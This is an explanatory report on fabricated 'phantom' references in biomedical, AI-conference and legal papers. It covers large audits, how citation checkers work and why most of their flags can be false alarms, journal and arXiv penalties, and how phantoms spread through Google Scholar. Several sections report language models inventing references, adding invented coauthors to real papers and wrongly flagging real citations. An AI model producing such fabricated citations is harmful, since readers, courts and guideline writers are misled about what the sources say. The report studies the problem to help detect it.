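Topaz and colleagues published the other large audit, *Fabricated citations*, as a letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026. It covers 2,471,758 biomedical papers that appeared in the open-access part of PubMed Central between January 2023 and February 18, 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method. The team's program fetched the record that each reference's identifier points to and compared it with the reference. If the two disagreed, further filters removed false alarms, and the program searched four databases for the cited title. The team classified a reference as fabricated if its title was found in none of them. If the title existed but the identifier was wrong, they recorded an ordinary reference error.

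Researchers found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, according to two of their universities, in Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) and a University of Eastern Finland announcement. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the total as 4,406, probably because two digits were swapped by mistake.

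In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference. By 2025 the share had risen to one in 458, and in 2026, up to February 18, it was one in 277. Review articles, which summarize earlier research, had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other papers. Topaz told 林 that reviews have longer reference lists and that researchers most often turn to AI when summarizing the literature. Phantoms in reviews may also do more harm, because clinical guideline writers rely on reviews.

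In both audits, the sharpest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Slow publishing can't fully explain this lag. Topaz's team points out that journals take 100–200 days to publish a submission, but Zhao's team saw the same timing on preprint servers, where papers appear with little delay. Zhao's team suggests that newer AI search tools and research assistants, which gather citations automatically, may have contributed.

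Neither audit can show who or what invented a particular reference. Topaz's team also suspects paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts. In one surgical journal, the same two people were core coauthors of 11 papers in 2025, on subjects as far apart as gene editing and gut bacteria. Those papers contained 15 fabricated references in total.

### Why the two totals are so far apart

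Both teams examined PubMed Central, yet Zhao's estimate for August 2025 alone is twice what Topaz's team found in just over three years. Topaz's team found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025. With about 39 checked references per paper, that is roughly 0.013% of references. Zhao's figure for August is 0.27%, about twenty times as high.

Much of the gap probably comes from which references each team could check. The *Lancet* audit checked only 97.1 million of the 125.6 million references in its papers, because the others had no usable identifier. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) says a reference needed a PubMed ID, while Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, say a DOI was also enough. Either way, a nonexistent work has no identifier of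 its own, so the audit could catch a phantom only if the reference carried the identifier of a real work.

A commenter on Retraction Watch's article suspects that publishers' software often attaches these identifiers by loose matching. The commenter also listed nine apparent phantom references with made-up DOIs in a 2025 materials science paper. The audit could not have included them, because the journal is not in PubMed Central.

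The two methods also treat doubtful cases differently. Topaz's team discarded any reference a filter could explain, and estimated that 91% of the references it called fabricated really were. It did not measure what share of all phantoms it had caught. Zhao's team made its estimate without judging each reference, so the figure includes phantoms that would be hard to confirm individually, along with any unrelated rise in matching failures. The *Lancet* total is therefore best read as a minimum. Zhao's estimate is a better guide to the scale of the problem if ordinary matching failures have stayed about as common as they were in 2022.

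In a simple count of unmatched citations, matching errors can easily outnumber fabricated references. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, corrects an earlier version of the same paper, which had reported that 17% of citations in 50 survey papers about language models were phantoms. Most of those came from errors in reading PDF files, such as including stray text after a valid DOI. İlter then used the survey papers' source files instead and found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. Subtracting a baseline from an earlier period removes such errors only if they are equally common in both periods.

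### Conferences and a sample from large publishers

*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 editions of ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three peer-reviewed conferences on language technology. A program flagged 2,950 papers that cited titles it could not match, and the researchers checked these by hand, stopping at the first phantom reference in each paper. The number of papers with at least one phantom reference rose from 20 in 2024 to 275 in 2025. These counts are minimums because the program looked mainly at references that mention arXiv or one of these conferences.

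*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) ran a similar check on accepted papers from three machine-learning conferences and USENIX Security, a computer security conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027) studied research on teaching computing and confirmed three phantom references at the field's main annual symposium in 2025 and 17 in 2026.

Naddaf and Quill investigated references across fields for *Nature*. Grounded AI, working with them, sampled more than 4,000 publications from 2025, in equal numbers from five large publishers. It ranked them by how many serious faults their references had and how closely the faults resembled those in 20,000 test papers written by AI models. *Nature*'s journalists then checked the 100 most suspicious publications by hand. Of these, 65 cited at least one publication that did not seem to exist. The suspicious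 references in 22 others were real, and 13 cases remained unclear.

If the rate of 65 in 4,000 holds for the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 of them contain a phantom reference. This estimate is rough because the sample leaves out small publishers, which have fewer resources for checking. The 65 are also a minimum, because a few hundred lower-ranked publications showed some risk and nobody checked them by hand.

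| Audit | What counts as a phantom | Papers affected |
|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | The identifier leads to a different work, and none of four databases has the title | 0.2% (2025) |
| Sakai and colleagues | No such work turns up, or the nearest one differs in at least two main details, such as title and authors | 2.6% (2025) |
| Russinovich and colleagues | The work does not exist, or the author list is substantially wrong | About 5% of NeurIPS and USENIX Security papers have two or more (2025) |
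| Denny and colleagues | Repeated searches find no matching publication, and the entry contains provably false details | 2.3% (2026 symposium) |
| Naddaf and Quill | The cited publication does not seem to exist | At least 1.6% (2025) |

Some of these definitions include real papers with the wrong authors, which Zhao's title search would normally accept. This difference could help explain why results for the same conference disagree. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* reports that GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and confirmed at least 100 phantoms in 51 of them, about 1%. Russinovich and colleagues estimate that about 5% of that year's NeurIPS papers contain two or more likely phantoms.

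*GhostCite* reports a lower figure for eight conferences on AI and security, including NeurIPS. According to Tay, an average of 1.07% of their papers from 2020–2025 contained an invalid or fabricated citation. But the rate rose by 80.9% in 2025.

### Few per paper, and more from newcomers

Most affected papers contain very few phantoms. In the *Lancet* audit, 91% had only one or two. On arXiv, Zhao and colleagues found that the share of papers with a few unmatched references (up to 10% of the list) rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with half or more unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. They think authors accept a chatbot's mix of real and invented suggestions without checking them all.

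Some papers contain many phantom references. Of the 30 references that Topaz's team could check in a paper on a urinary surgery technique, 18 were fabricated. Eleven of the 13 phantom references that İlter found in a sample of 50 papers came from two papers, but the sample is too small to show how common this is.

Authors who cite phantoms tend to have less experience. Zhao's team paired each paper that had an unmatched reference with a similar paper that had none, and compared how much the last-named authors had published before 2023. Using the same baseline method to separate phantoms from ordinary errors, they estimated that authors who cited phantoms had 73% fewer earlier papers on SSRN, about 62% fewer on arXiv and bioRxiv, and 27% fewer in PubMed Central. Newcomers know the literature less well, so they are less likely to notice that a paper does not exist. By 2025 these authors were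 publishing nearly as much as the others, so they can introduce more phantoms.

Papers with few authors also had higher rates, perhaps because fewer people read the reference list. But a senior coauthor does not always prevent the problem. In December 2025, a journal retracted a paper on fertility in Hong Kong over AI-invented references. Its first author was a doctoral student, and its corresponding author, who deals with the journal, was a professor.

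Phantom references often name invented authors too. When Zhao's team could link a name in an arXiv paper's phantom reference to a real researcher, that person had on average 69% more publications and 58% more citations than researchers named in comparable real references. The names were also somewhat more likely to be male. The real references in papers with phantoms were also skewed toward prominent authors. If chatbots suggested many of these real references, they may be shifting far more credit to prominent researchers through them than through phantoms, because real references are much more numerous.

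### Where moderation and peer review fail

Volunteer moderators and software briefly screen papers for suitability before arXiv posts them. Zhao's team obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were phantoms, about 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Moderators rarely examine reference lists, so they probably rejected most of these manuscripts for other faults. The team estimates that 78.8% of phantom references still passed the screening.

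Journals appear to miss most phantom references, even though their reviewers read the whole paper. Zhao's team started with bioRxiv preprints that had at least one unmatched reference and found published versions of 2,241 of them in PubMed Central. They estimate that 85.3% of the phantoms in these preprints were still there in the journal version.

That figure covers only papers that journals accepted, so the comparison leaves out manuscripts that editors rejected because of their phantoms and nobody else published. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, told Naddaf and Quill that the journal rejected about a quarter of some 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. Joe Shockman of Grounded AI says that its software flags about ten times as many problem citations in submissions as in published papers, and he concludes that publishers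 catch a large share of them. Shockman sells this software to publishers, and some flagged citations are real, but the difference is large. Both findings can be true if journals stop many phantoms by rejecting the whole paper but seldom clean up the reference lists of papers they accept.

Even several expert reviewers can miss a phantom reference. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, studied the 100 phantoms that GPTZero found in NeurIPS papers and notes that three to five reviewers had read each paper. Sakai and colleagues explain that reviewers are likely to notice an invented title only in their own narrow area of expertise, and that conferences now ask them to read many papers on unfamiliar subjects under tight deadlines. In PubMed Central, Zhao's team found markedly fewer phantoms in the most influential tenth of journals and markedly more in the least influential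 tenth, but no clear trend among the rest.

### Disputes over what to count

Ella Flemyng, head of research integrity at Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the *Lancet* findings were serious but that the letter gave too little detail about its methods. The team had validated its AI-assisted approach on 500 records, but Flemyng wanted to know more about how it had designed the system and corrected errors. Her objection casts more doubt on the total than on the trend. If false alarms occurred at a steady rate, they would make up a larger share of the low count for 2023, and the real increase would be steeper than reported.

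Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics at Northwestern University, called the analysis "simplistic" because it gives every phantom reference the same weight. Some references only provide background, while others serve as data. If a review article draws its conclusion from 20 studies and five of them do not exist, the conclusion is in doubt. Topaz agrees that this difference matters when deciding what to do with a paper, but the published counts do not reflect it.

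Hosseini considers phantoms the "tip of the iceberg" and thinks inaccurate, biased or incomplete AI-generated citations are a bigger problem. The evidence for this is indirect but fairly strong. According to the *Lancet* letter, as quoted by CIDRAP, about one in four references in medical journal articles contains errors. Some of these are probably only wrong page numbers or misspelled names. But if just one in ten misrepresents its source, misattributed citations are about nine times as common as phantoms in PubMed Central, even by Zhao's higher estimate.

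## Checking references before a paper or brief is accepted

Most automated checkers test only whether a cited work exists, not whether it supports the claim. Authors can run one before submitting a paper, and journals and conferences increasingly run them on submissions. But because phantom references are rare, even a fairly accurate checker can flag many more real references than phantom ones.

### How a checker works and where it fails

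A typical reference-checking program extracts the reference list from a document and splits each entry into fields such as title, authors, year and DOI. It looks these up in PubMed, OpenAlex or Crossref, a registry where publishers record the details of works with DOIs. A program for checking court filings searches a case-law database instead. The program then scores how closely the best record matches the entry, and a person examines any entries that remain in doubt.

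İlter describes how one such program scores references. The program looks up the DOI and measures how similar the title registered there is to the cited title, based on how many letters would have to change to make them match. A similarity of 85% or more confirms the reference, while a score below 50% suggests that the DOI belongs to a different work. If the DOI doesn't settle the matter, the program looks up the arXiv number, if there is one, and then searches Crossref and OpenAlex. A best score between 50% and 85% counts as a partial match. The program labels a reference "not found" only if every search ran properly and nothing reached 50%. If a database didn't respond, it uses the label "not checked" instead, because a failed search isn't evidence that a work doesn't exist.

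Text taken from a PDF often loses the spaces between items, and unusual reference styles can also cause errors in the software, according to Naddaf and Quill. The databases also have gaps. İlter found that 19 real works were missing from the indexes the program searched, and that 79 other doubtful entries were blog posts, theses, technical reports and similar material. Print-only books are easy to miss for the same reason. The machine-learning conference ICLR (2026) reports that its checker flagged real papers whose non-English titles the authors had translated into English.

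Scoring can also let phantoms through. A checker that compares only titles will accept a real title with invented authors. İlter calls references "chimeric" when they combine parts of real publications into one that doesn't exist. One of them has the arXiv number of a real 2023 paper, Self-Refine, but lists invented authors and adds "with GPT-4" to the title. Anyone who looks up the number will find a paper that seems to confirm the reference.

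Comparing the authors exposes such a reference if the search finds the real paper. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a tool that flagged 94 of 100 confirmed phantom references from NeurIPS papers, mostly because the authors did not match. The test included no real references, so it could not measure how many the tool would wrongly flag. İlter's author comparison identified only two of nine chimeric references. For five of the others, the title had changed so much that searching for it no longer led to the real work.

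### How an estimate of 17% became 0.14%

İlter's own first attempt shows how badly extraction errors can distort a result. The first version of the paper, in January 2026, reported that 17.0% of citations in 50 surveys of language-model research could not be traced. İlter took this as evidence of endemic fabrication and projected how the errors would accumulate from one survey to the next. A reader then asked how the 17% fitted the paper's own breakdown of the failures, and İlter re-examined the data.

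The first program had read the references from PDF files. Of the 154 citations it classed as broken links, 116 had stray text attached to the DOI. The program had also recovered no citations from 16 of the 50 papers. İlter could not reproduce the figures for individual papers. The study period turned out to be four and a half months, not 16.

For the second version, released in November, İlter used the source files from which the authors had produced their papers. These gave 9,281 references, compared with 5,514 before. İlter set aside 269 that were not scholarly works or that the program could not check, leaving 9,012. The program verified 8,645 and recognized 41 more as real works with a faulty identifier. İlter went through the remaining 326 with help from Claude and judged 13 to be fabrications, or 0.14% of the total (95% confidence interval 0.08–0.25%).

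İlter also traced the 939 citations that the first program had flagged as phantoms. The new program verified 652 of them as real works. Another 208 matched no reference in the source files and were probably scraps of tables and captions. None of the 939 was among the 13 fabrications, nine of which were in papers from which the first program had extracted nothing.

Even the better program needed a person to check its results. Its automatic pass flagged 49 references as possible fabrications, but only five of them were fabricated, and it classed the other eight fabrications as partial matches. The final figure is also less certain than the interval suggests, because nobody else checked İlter's verdicts and İlter reached 280 of them without a separate search. But the automatic pass clearly flagged too many references. Denny and colleagues similarly found that most suspicious-looking references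 in computing education research were ordinary irregularities or valid variants.

### Why most flags can be false alarms

Zhao's team estimated that 0.27% of references in PubMed Central were phantoms in August 2025. Suppose a checker catches 95% of phantoms and wrongly flags 1% of real references. Among 100,000 references there would be 270 phantoms, of which it would flag about 257. It would also flag about 997 of the 99,730 real references. Only 257 of the 1,254 flags, about one in five, would be right. In general:

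share of flags that are right = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

Here p is the share of references that are phantoms, r is the share of phantoms that the checker catches (its recall), and f is the share of real references that it wrongly flags (its false-positive rate). When p is this small, the share of flags that are correct depends far more on f than on r. Catching every phantom would hardly change that share, but halving f would raise it to about one in three.

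The same checker is more useful where phantom references are common. If submitted manuscripts contained ten times as many, nearly three in four flags would be correct. But if the errors are independent, about a third of papers whose 40 references are all real would still get at least one false flag.

Existing tools have much higher false-positive rates than the one in this example. Badalova and Mayr ran five of them on 104 references from three documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found faults in 33.

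| Tool | Faulty references caught (of 33) | Real references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The false-positive rates range from 28% to 75%. These figures are rough because the test is small and its faulty references include real works with a wrong author or DOI. HalRef's results may be worse because it is built for PDFs in the layout of one family of conferences.

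*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) presents a larger test of 2,526 real and faulty references. Most of the faulty ones were made by altering real entries. The paper tests twelve language models as checkers without access to any database. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 92% of the faulty references but wrongly flagged 16% of the real ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged only 5% but missed about half of the faulty ones. If 2% of references were faulty, about 16% of those Gemini flagged would actually be faulty, and no other model in the group would do better.

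Giving the models a lookup tool did not solve this. With the tool, Sonnet caught 99% of the faulty references but wrongly flagged 43% of the real ones. The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found no match, although real papers are often missing from some databases. New papers are also prone to being wrongly flagged. GPT-5.1, working from memory, wrongly flagged 41% of real references in the main test and 76% in a set of more recent papers.

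In the design that did best, a rule-based program checks every reference and passes only the uncertain ones to a language model. The combination caught 99% of the faulty references with a false-positive rate of 3.7%, the lowest in the main results but still well above the 1% in the example. Kim and colleagues had developed the program alongside the test, so they treat the result as an upper bound. Accuracy can also change without warning when a checker relies on a model that another company hosts. On the same references, Claude Opus 4.7 had a false-positive rate of 7% in May 2026 and 15% in September.

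### How often current models still invent references

Checking still matters because models still invent references. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked the models to supply it without web search. Overall, 55.4% of the answers named a paper that the team could not find in any of four indexes. For the five models first released in 2026, the share was 35.3%.

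Claude Opus 4.8 invented references at the lowest rate, 10.2%, largely because it declined to answer about half the time. When it answered, it invented 21.3% of the references. Declining is the right response when a model can't give a correct reference, but only two of the 26 models did it often. The most accurate model, Claude Opus 4.6, got every field right in 54.6% of its answers. Even when models named a real paper with a working identifier, about half of the author lists were wrong, usually because they listed invented coauthors after the correct first author, an error that a checker looking only at the first author would miss.

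The rate of invented citations depends on the task. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson at Princeton University gave about 100 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of free ChatGPT models (*Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*). After earlier models had improved, GPT-5.1 did significantly worse, inventing 6.57% of its citations. Drafting is probably an easier test, because the model can choose which cases to cite. But newer models also cite more cases per document, and less familiar ones, which leaves more to check. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) found the same growth in citations among Chinese models released in 2026 when they worked offline. It suggests that they learned to cite habitually from training with search tools, and still do so when they can't search.

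Models with web search still make many errors in references. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* tested three such models by giving them each paper's title and authors for 931 real papers and asking for complete references. Of the resulting entries, 50.9% were correct in every field, and accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for famous ones. An ordinary program then fetched each paper's official record, and the models revised their entries to match. This raised the share of fully correct entries to 78.3% and introduced new errors in 0.8% of cases. When the models searched and corrected in one pass, accuracy improved less, and new errors appeared in 4.8% of cases.

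A checking step removed most of the confirmed failures in web addresses. Rao and colleagues gave three models with search a small program that tests whether an address works and, if not, whether the Wayback Machine has a copy. The models could then replace bad addresses before they answered. Broken addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

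Those final figures are probably a little too good. The program could not determine whether about a fifth of GPT-5.1's and Claude's addresses worked, although most of a sample of such addresses worked in a real browser. The paper also classes 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final addresses as likely hallucinations, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.6%. The program also helps only if the model acts on its results. In a preliminary test, the smaller GPT-5-nano kept proposing addresses that the program had just rejected.

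### Letting a model cite only by identifier

In the design that Tay describes, a model cites a retrieved passage only by its code, and an ordinary program replaces the code with the stored reference. This prevents phantom references. For example, if someone asks which public branch library is the oldest in Singapore, the model answers that it is the one in Queenstown and adds the code of the supporting passage. If the model makes up a code, the program finds no matching passage and no reference appears. The model also cannot add invented coauthors, because it never writes an author list.

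Tay cites a 2023 thesis that found that early academic search tools built on retrieval, including Elicit and Scopus AI, did not fabricate references. They still made small mistakes, usually because the software copied an error in the stored record, such as a wrong publication year.

Citation by identifier addresses phantom references but not most misattributed citations, because it cannot ensure that a passage supports the claim it is attached to. Tay says that no method of detecting such a mismatch is foolproof. The source may also be a retracted paper, or one that a model wrote and that contains phantom references.

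### Checking legal citations automatically

Legal checkers have also begun to look at those harder errors. Liu and colleagues built a test called LePhantomCite from 1,300 excerpts of legal briefs. Most come from federal appeals briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers commonly used chatbots, and the team inserted errors into them. GPT-5, with access to legal databases and the web, caught 82.8% of the errors overall.

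| Error | Share that GPT-5 caught |
|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100% |
| The volume and page number belong to a different case | 97.1% |
| The case does not support the claim | 84.0% |
| The quotation is not exact | 82.6% |
| The cited page is wrong | 18.2% |

The last figure reflects a lack of access more than a lack of ability, because free databases often omit the official page numbers. GPT-5 also found more than ten mistakes that the lawyers had made in the original briefs. However, the Princeton account gives no false-positive rate, so a court cannot tell how much work the system would save its clerks.

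The team suggests that courts screen documents at or before filing and give people without lawyers free tools for checking citations. These tools would make it easier to obey rules like Florida's, which hold every signer responsible for accurate citations. As a precedent for automated screening, Los Angeles County has worked with Stanford University on AI tools that look for defects in default judgments (rulings against a party who never responded). But free citation checkers need free case law, and Canada's public database, CanLII, lets anyone look up a case but blocks automated agents.

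### Screening and penalties

Several publishers now screen references when a manuscript arrives. According to Naddaf and Quill, Frontiers' own software flags possible reference problems in about 5% of manuscripts, though some are false alarms, and IOP Publishing uses Grounded AI's checker for all the journals it owns. Springer Nature withdraws submissions found to contain hallucinated references, while Sage and Taylor & Francis may ask for a revision if the errors don't affect the conclusions. In *The Lancet*, Topaz's team called for automated checks before peer review, but The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* describes the scientific community's response to date as patchy.

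Conferences have gone further. For ICLR 2026, GPTZero screened more than 700,000 citations and flagged 9,000 of them in about 1,000 manuscripts. The flagged share was 1.3%, close to that in the worked example above. At least three people reviewed each flagged manuscript, and the organizers rejected every one with a confirmed hallucination but allowed appeals. They declined to tell *Nature* how many they rejected for this reason. ICLR rejected 779 of 19,525 submissions without full review for violations of all kinds, so at most 4% of submissions were rejected for hallucinated references.

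The language-technology conference ACL checked references in the final versions of papers it had accepted for 2026. It found over 100 papers with nonexistent references and rejected them all, though reviewers had caught many such papers earlier. For EMNLP 2026, GPTZero says its software will check every reference in every submission. Senior committee members examine the flags, and if a paper has any "unverifiable" reference, all its authors may be barred from submitting in 2026 and 2027. That wording is risky because a real but obscure work can also be impossible to verify.

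arXiv's penalty became public in May 2026, when Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, described it in a thread on X. 404 Media quotes the terms: a one-year ban for authors whose submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a language model's output. Hallucinated references count as evidence, as do leftover chatbot remarks and placeholder data. After the ban, a peer-reviewed venue must accept an author's papers before arXiv will take them.

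CERN Courier (2026) gives a milder account from arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson. Suspended authors can ask for reinstatement, and only some must submit peer-reviewed work, typically three papers. Sigurðsson says arXiv finds suspect papers through a detection algorithm and reader complaints.

A phantom reference shows that nobody checked the entry, but it doesn't prove that a model wrote it, since people produced phantoms before chatbots existed. ACL avoids this problem by rejecting nonexistent references regardless of their origin. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* raises doubts about enforcement, and the volume of papers is another obstacle. arXiv received 42,000 new papers in October 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). If each had 40 references,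 a checker with a 1% false-positive rate would produce about 17,000 false flags a month.

ACL's rejections show that screening removes some phantom references, but there is little evidence yet on whether the penalties make authors more careful. The *Lancet* audit ends in February 2026 and Zhao's data end in August 2025, so neither covers the months since arXiv's announcement. A later fall in flagged references would also be hard to interpret, because authors who run the same checkers before submitting will remove what those checkers detect and may leave in chimeric references and misattributed citations. Sigurðsson expects any one tool to have a short useful life, because AI systems keep changing and users adapt to arXiv's measures.

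## How a work that does not exist collects citations

A phantom reference that gets past every check first appears in a single reference list, which few people will read. But citation indexes may copy that list within days. Depending on how an index treats references to works that don't exist, other people may then be able to find the phantom and cite it. Some nonexistent works have collected dozens of citations, and one has more than 500.

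### What an index does with a reference it cannot match

Tay describes four steps in building a citation index. The operator collects a set of works, such as all the articles in certain journals. A program extracts the reference list from each work and tries to match every reference to a work in the collection. It then totals the matches to give each work a citation count. Matching is the hardest step because authors abbreviate journal titles in different ways, misspell names and leave out details. Real papers lose citations they should have if the program requires near-perfect agreement, but matching too loosely adds citations to papers that nobody cited.

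A phantom reference should match nothing, and the main indexes handle that outcome differently.

| Index | What happens to an unmatched reference |
|---|---|
| Google Scholar | It may become a citation-only entry with its own citation count |
| OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar | It apparently gets no entry |
| Scopus, Web of Science | Users can find the text of the reference through a separate, little-known search |

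The middle row relies on Tay's own observation of how the two indexes behave. Many of Google Scholar's citation-only entries are for real works, such as Tay's blog posts, which scholars have cited. Others are hard to classify. *GhostCite* describes a supposed 2018 article on detecting tampered computer chips, cited in a 2024 security paper. Google Scholar lists the article only because other papers cite it, mostly by the same group of researchers, and the volume and page numbers don't fit the journal. The article could be an internal report that outsiders can't see, or it may never have existed.

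According to Google Scholar's *Search Help*, the index also lists court cases that appear in it only as citations in indexed opinions or journal articles, so as to include influential older or foreign cases that are not online. An invented case could presumably be listed the same way, even if a judge mentioned it only to condemn the fabrication.

Loose matching causes a different error, in which a reference to a phantom paper adds to a real paper's citation count. This seems to be why Google Scholar notified Cabanac about the dental paper, since the false reference had a title similar to his preprint's. The error was useful here because it alerted the one person sure to notice it. Usually it just inflates the real paper's count and sends anyone who follows the link to the wrong source.

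Google Scholar picks up errors much faster than corrections. It adds new papers several times a week, but usually takes six to nine months, and sometimes a year or more, to update existing records. The journal corrected the dental paper in March 2026, so Google Scholar might not show the correction until 2027.

### More entries for works nobody can find

Citation-only entries are becoming more common. Zhao and colleagues counted references that matched no paper in their databases or in Google Scholar but still appeared in Google Scholar as a citation-only entry or as an exact title inside another paper. The share of such references rose steeply from mid-2024 in all four collections they studied. Some of these references are to real works that are not online, but it is hard to see why those would suddenly become more common in 2024.

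Zhao's team note that Google Scholar can index an invented reference from the first paper that cites it. The number of entries would therefore grow with the number of invented references even if each were cited only once, so the rise does not show that authors are copying them from each other. Tay suspects that Google Scholar creates an entry only after several papers cite a work, but this is a guess.

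The entries do make a search less reliable as proof that a work exists. Han, Manoharan and colleagues describe this as their most unexpected finding in *When Citations Lead Nowhere*. They examined more than 3,200 peer-reviewed papers from 2023–2025, on AI in education and related subjects, and found 69 (2.16%) with at least one reference they could not verify, though some of these references may be real. Checking selected cases by hand, they found that a search for a missing article can turn up apparent evidence that it exists, because other papers have cited it.

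### What repeated misprints reveal about copying

Researchers copied references from each other long before chatbots existed. A correctly copied reference looks just like one taken from the original paper, but the same misprint in several papers suggests copying. In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury used misprints to estimate how many citations are copies.

Simkin and Roychowdhury's main example was a 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless. By late 2002 it had about 4,300 citations, 196 of which contained a misprint in the volume, page or year. Those 196 included only 45 distinct misprints, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times. Critics replied that several people might independently make the same easy slip. *Stochastic modeling of citation slips* answers that even a slip accounting for one misprint in 50 should appear only about four times among 196.

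Suppose that whoever first made each misprint had consulted the original, and that everyone who repeated it had copied. The share of citers who consulted the original, R, is then the number of distinct misprints, D, divided by the total number, T:

R ≈ D/T = 45/196 ≈ 0.23

The other 151 citers, or 77%, copied the reference from somebody else. This estimate is probably generous to the citers, because some of those who introduced a new misprint may have been copying too. Simkin and Roychowdhury therefore built a model in which each new citer consults the original with probability R and otherwise copies the reference from a paper that already cites it. In both cases, the citer makes a new misprint with probability M. Once the share of misprinted citations has settled down,

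T/N = M + (1 − R)(1 − M) · T/N

where N is the total number of citations. The first term on the right covers new misprints, and the second covers faithful copies of old ones. With M estimated as 45/4,301, the equation gives R ≈ 0.22, almost the same as before. A further correction, for the fact that the share had not fully settled, lowers R to 0.17.

Simkin and Roychowdhury studied misprints in citations to twelve physics papers. The simple ratio of distinct to total misprints ranged from 12% to 58% across the papers and was 27% overall (248 of 914). From their full model, they concluded that authors had copied about 70–90% of citations.

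That range is approximate for several reasons. Some authors repeated their own misprints or those of a coauthor, and adjusting for this raises the simple ratio for the Kosterlitz–Thouless paper from 23% to 29%. When the team compared 88 of the misprints with the citing articles, 16 turned out to be errors in the citation database, not in the articles. The method also works only for very famous papers, since others do not collect enough misprints.

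Copying a reference also does not prove that someone hasn't read the paper. Tay cites this research as showing that only about 20% of citers read the originals, as Simkin and Roychowdhury do themselves. They argue that people who had the original had little reason to copy the reference from elsewhere, but concede they cannot prove it. The distinction hardly matters for phantoms, because copying a reference without looking up the work is enough to spread one.

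In the *GhostCite* survey, only 4.8% of respondents said they mainly copied references from other papers, while 72.6% used Google Scholar's "Cite" button and 17.9% exported references from publishers' sites. These figures are self-reported by fewer than a hundred people, but they suggest that errors now spread more through shared databases than from one reference list to another. The "Cite" button produces a formatted reference for a search result, so it could presumably produce one for a work that does not exist but has a citation-only entry.

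### How copying multiplies a phantom

A simple model shows how much copying can add. Suppose each appearance of a phantom leads, on average, to m further appearances in later papers. The first appearance produces m copies, those produce m² more, and so on. If m is below 1, the expected total is

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m)

With m = 0.1, a phantom appears 1.1 times on average, so copying barely matters. With m = 0.5 it appears twice, and with m = 0.9 ten times. If m reaches 1, the sum has no limit, and in practice the phantom would spread until people noticed it or lost interest in the subject.

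The misprints give one value for m. *Theory of citing* (Simkin and Roychowdhury, 2011) gives the average number of times a misprint propagates as (T − D)/D. For the Kosterlitz–Thouless paper, this is 151/45, or about 3.4. Including its first appearance, each misprint occurred about 4.4 times on average. Setting 1/(1 − m) equal to 4.4 gives m ≈ 0.77, the same as the share of citers who copied.

For a typical phantom, m is probably much lower. Thousands of physicists were going to cite Kosterlitz and Thouless anyway, and each of them might copy an existing misprint, but nobody is already planning to cite an invented paper. Anyone who tries to read the invented paper will also fail to find it, whereas a person with a wrong page number can still find the right article.

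Some misprints also spread much more than others. The most common one appeared 78 times, while the other 44 averaged fewer than three appearances each. In the model, early misprints have more time to be copied, and each copy gives later authors another chance to copy them. If phantoms behave similarly, most will never spread and a few will account for most of the copying.

When half of the people who would have copied a phantom citation look it up and drop it, the expected total can fall by much more than half. Suppose m, the average number of new copies each appearance leads to, is 0.9. Checking lowers it to 0.45, which cuts the expected total from ten appearances to 1.8. This works only if people look for the work itself, because someone who accepts a citation-only entry as confirmation will still copy the phantom.

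### Hundreds of citations without copying

A phantom can also become widely cited because many people get it from the same source. If it enters the literature independently k times, and each entry leads to the same average amount of copying, the expected number of citations is k/(1 − m). A large k can therefore produce a large total even if nobody copies from anyone's reference list.

The best-known case predates ChatGPT by years. Harzing and Kroonenberg (2017), in *The mystery of the phantom reference*, investigated "The art of writing a scientific article", supposedly published in 2000 by Van der Geer and two coauthors. Kroonenberg, a retired statistics professor, had noticed it in the author guidelines of an Elsevier journal and looked for it because he once had a colleague named Van de Geer. Elsevier had made it up to show authors how to format a reference. In October 2017, Web of Science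 listed 398 papers that cited the nonexistent article.

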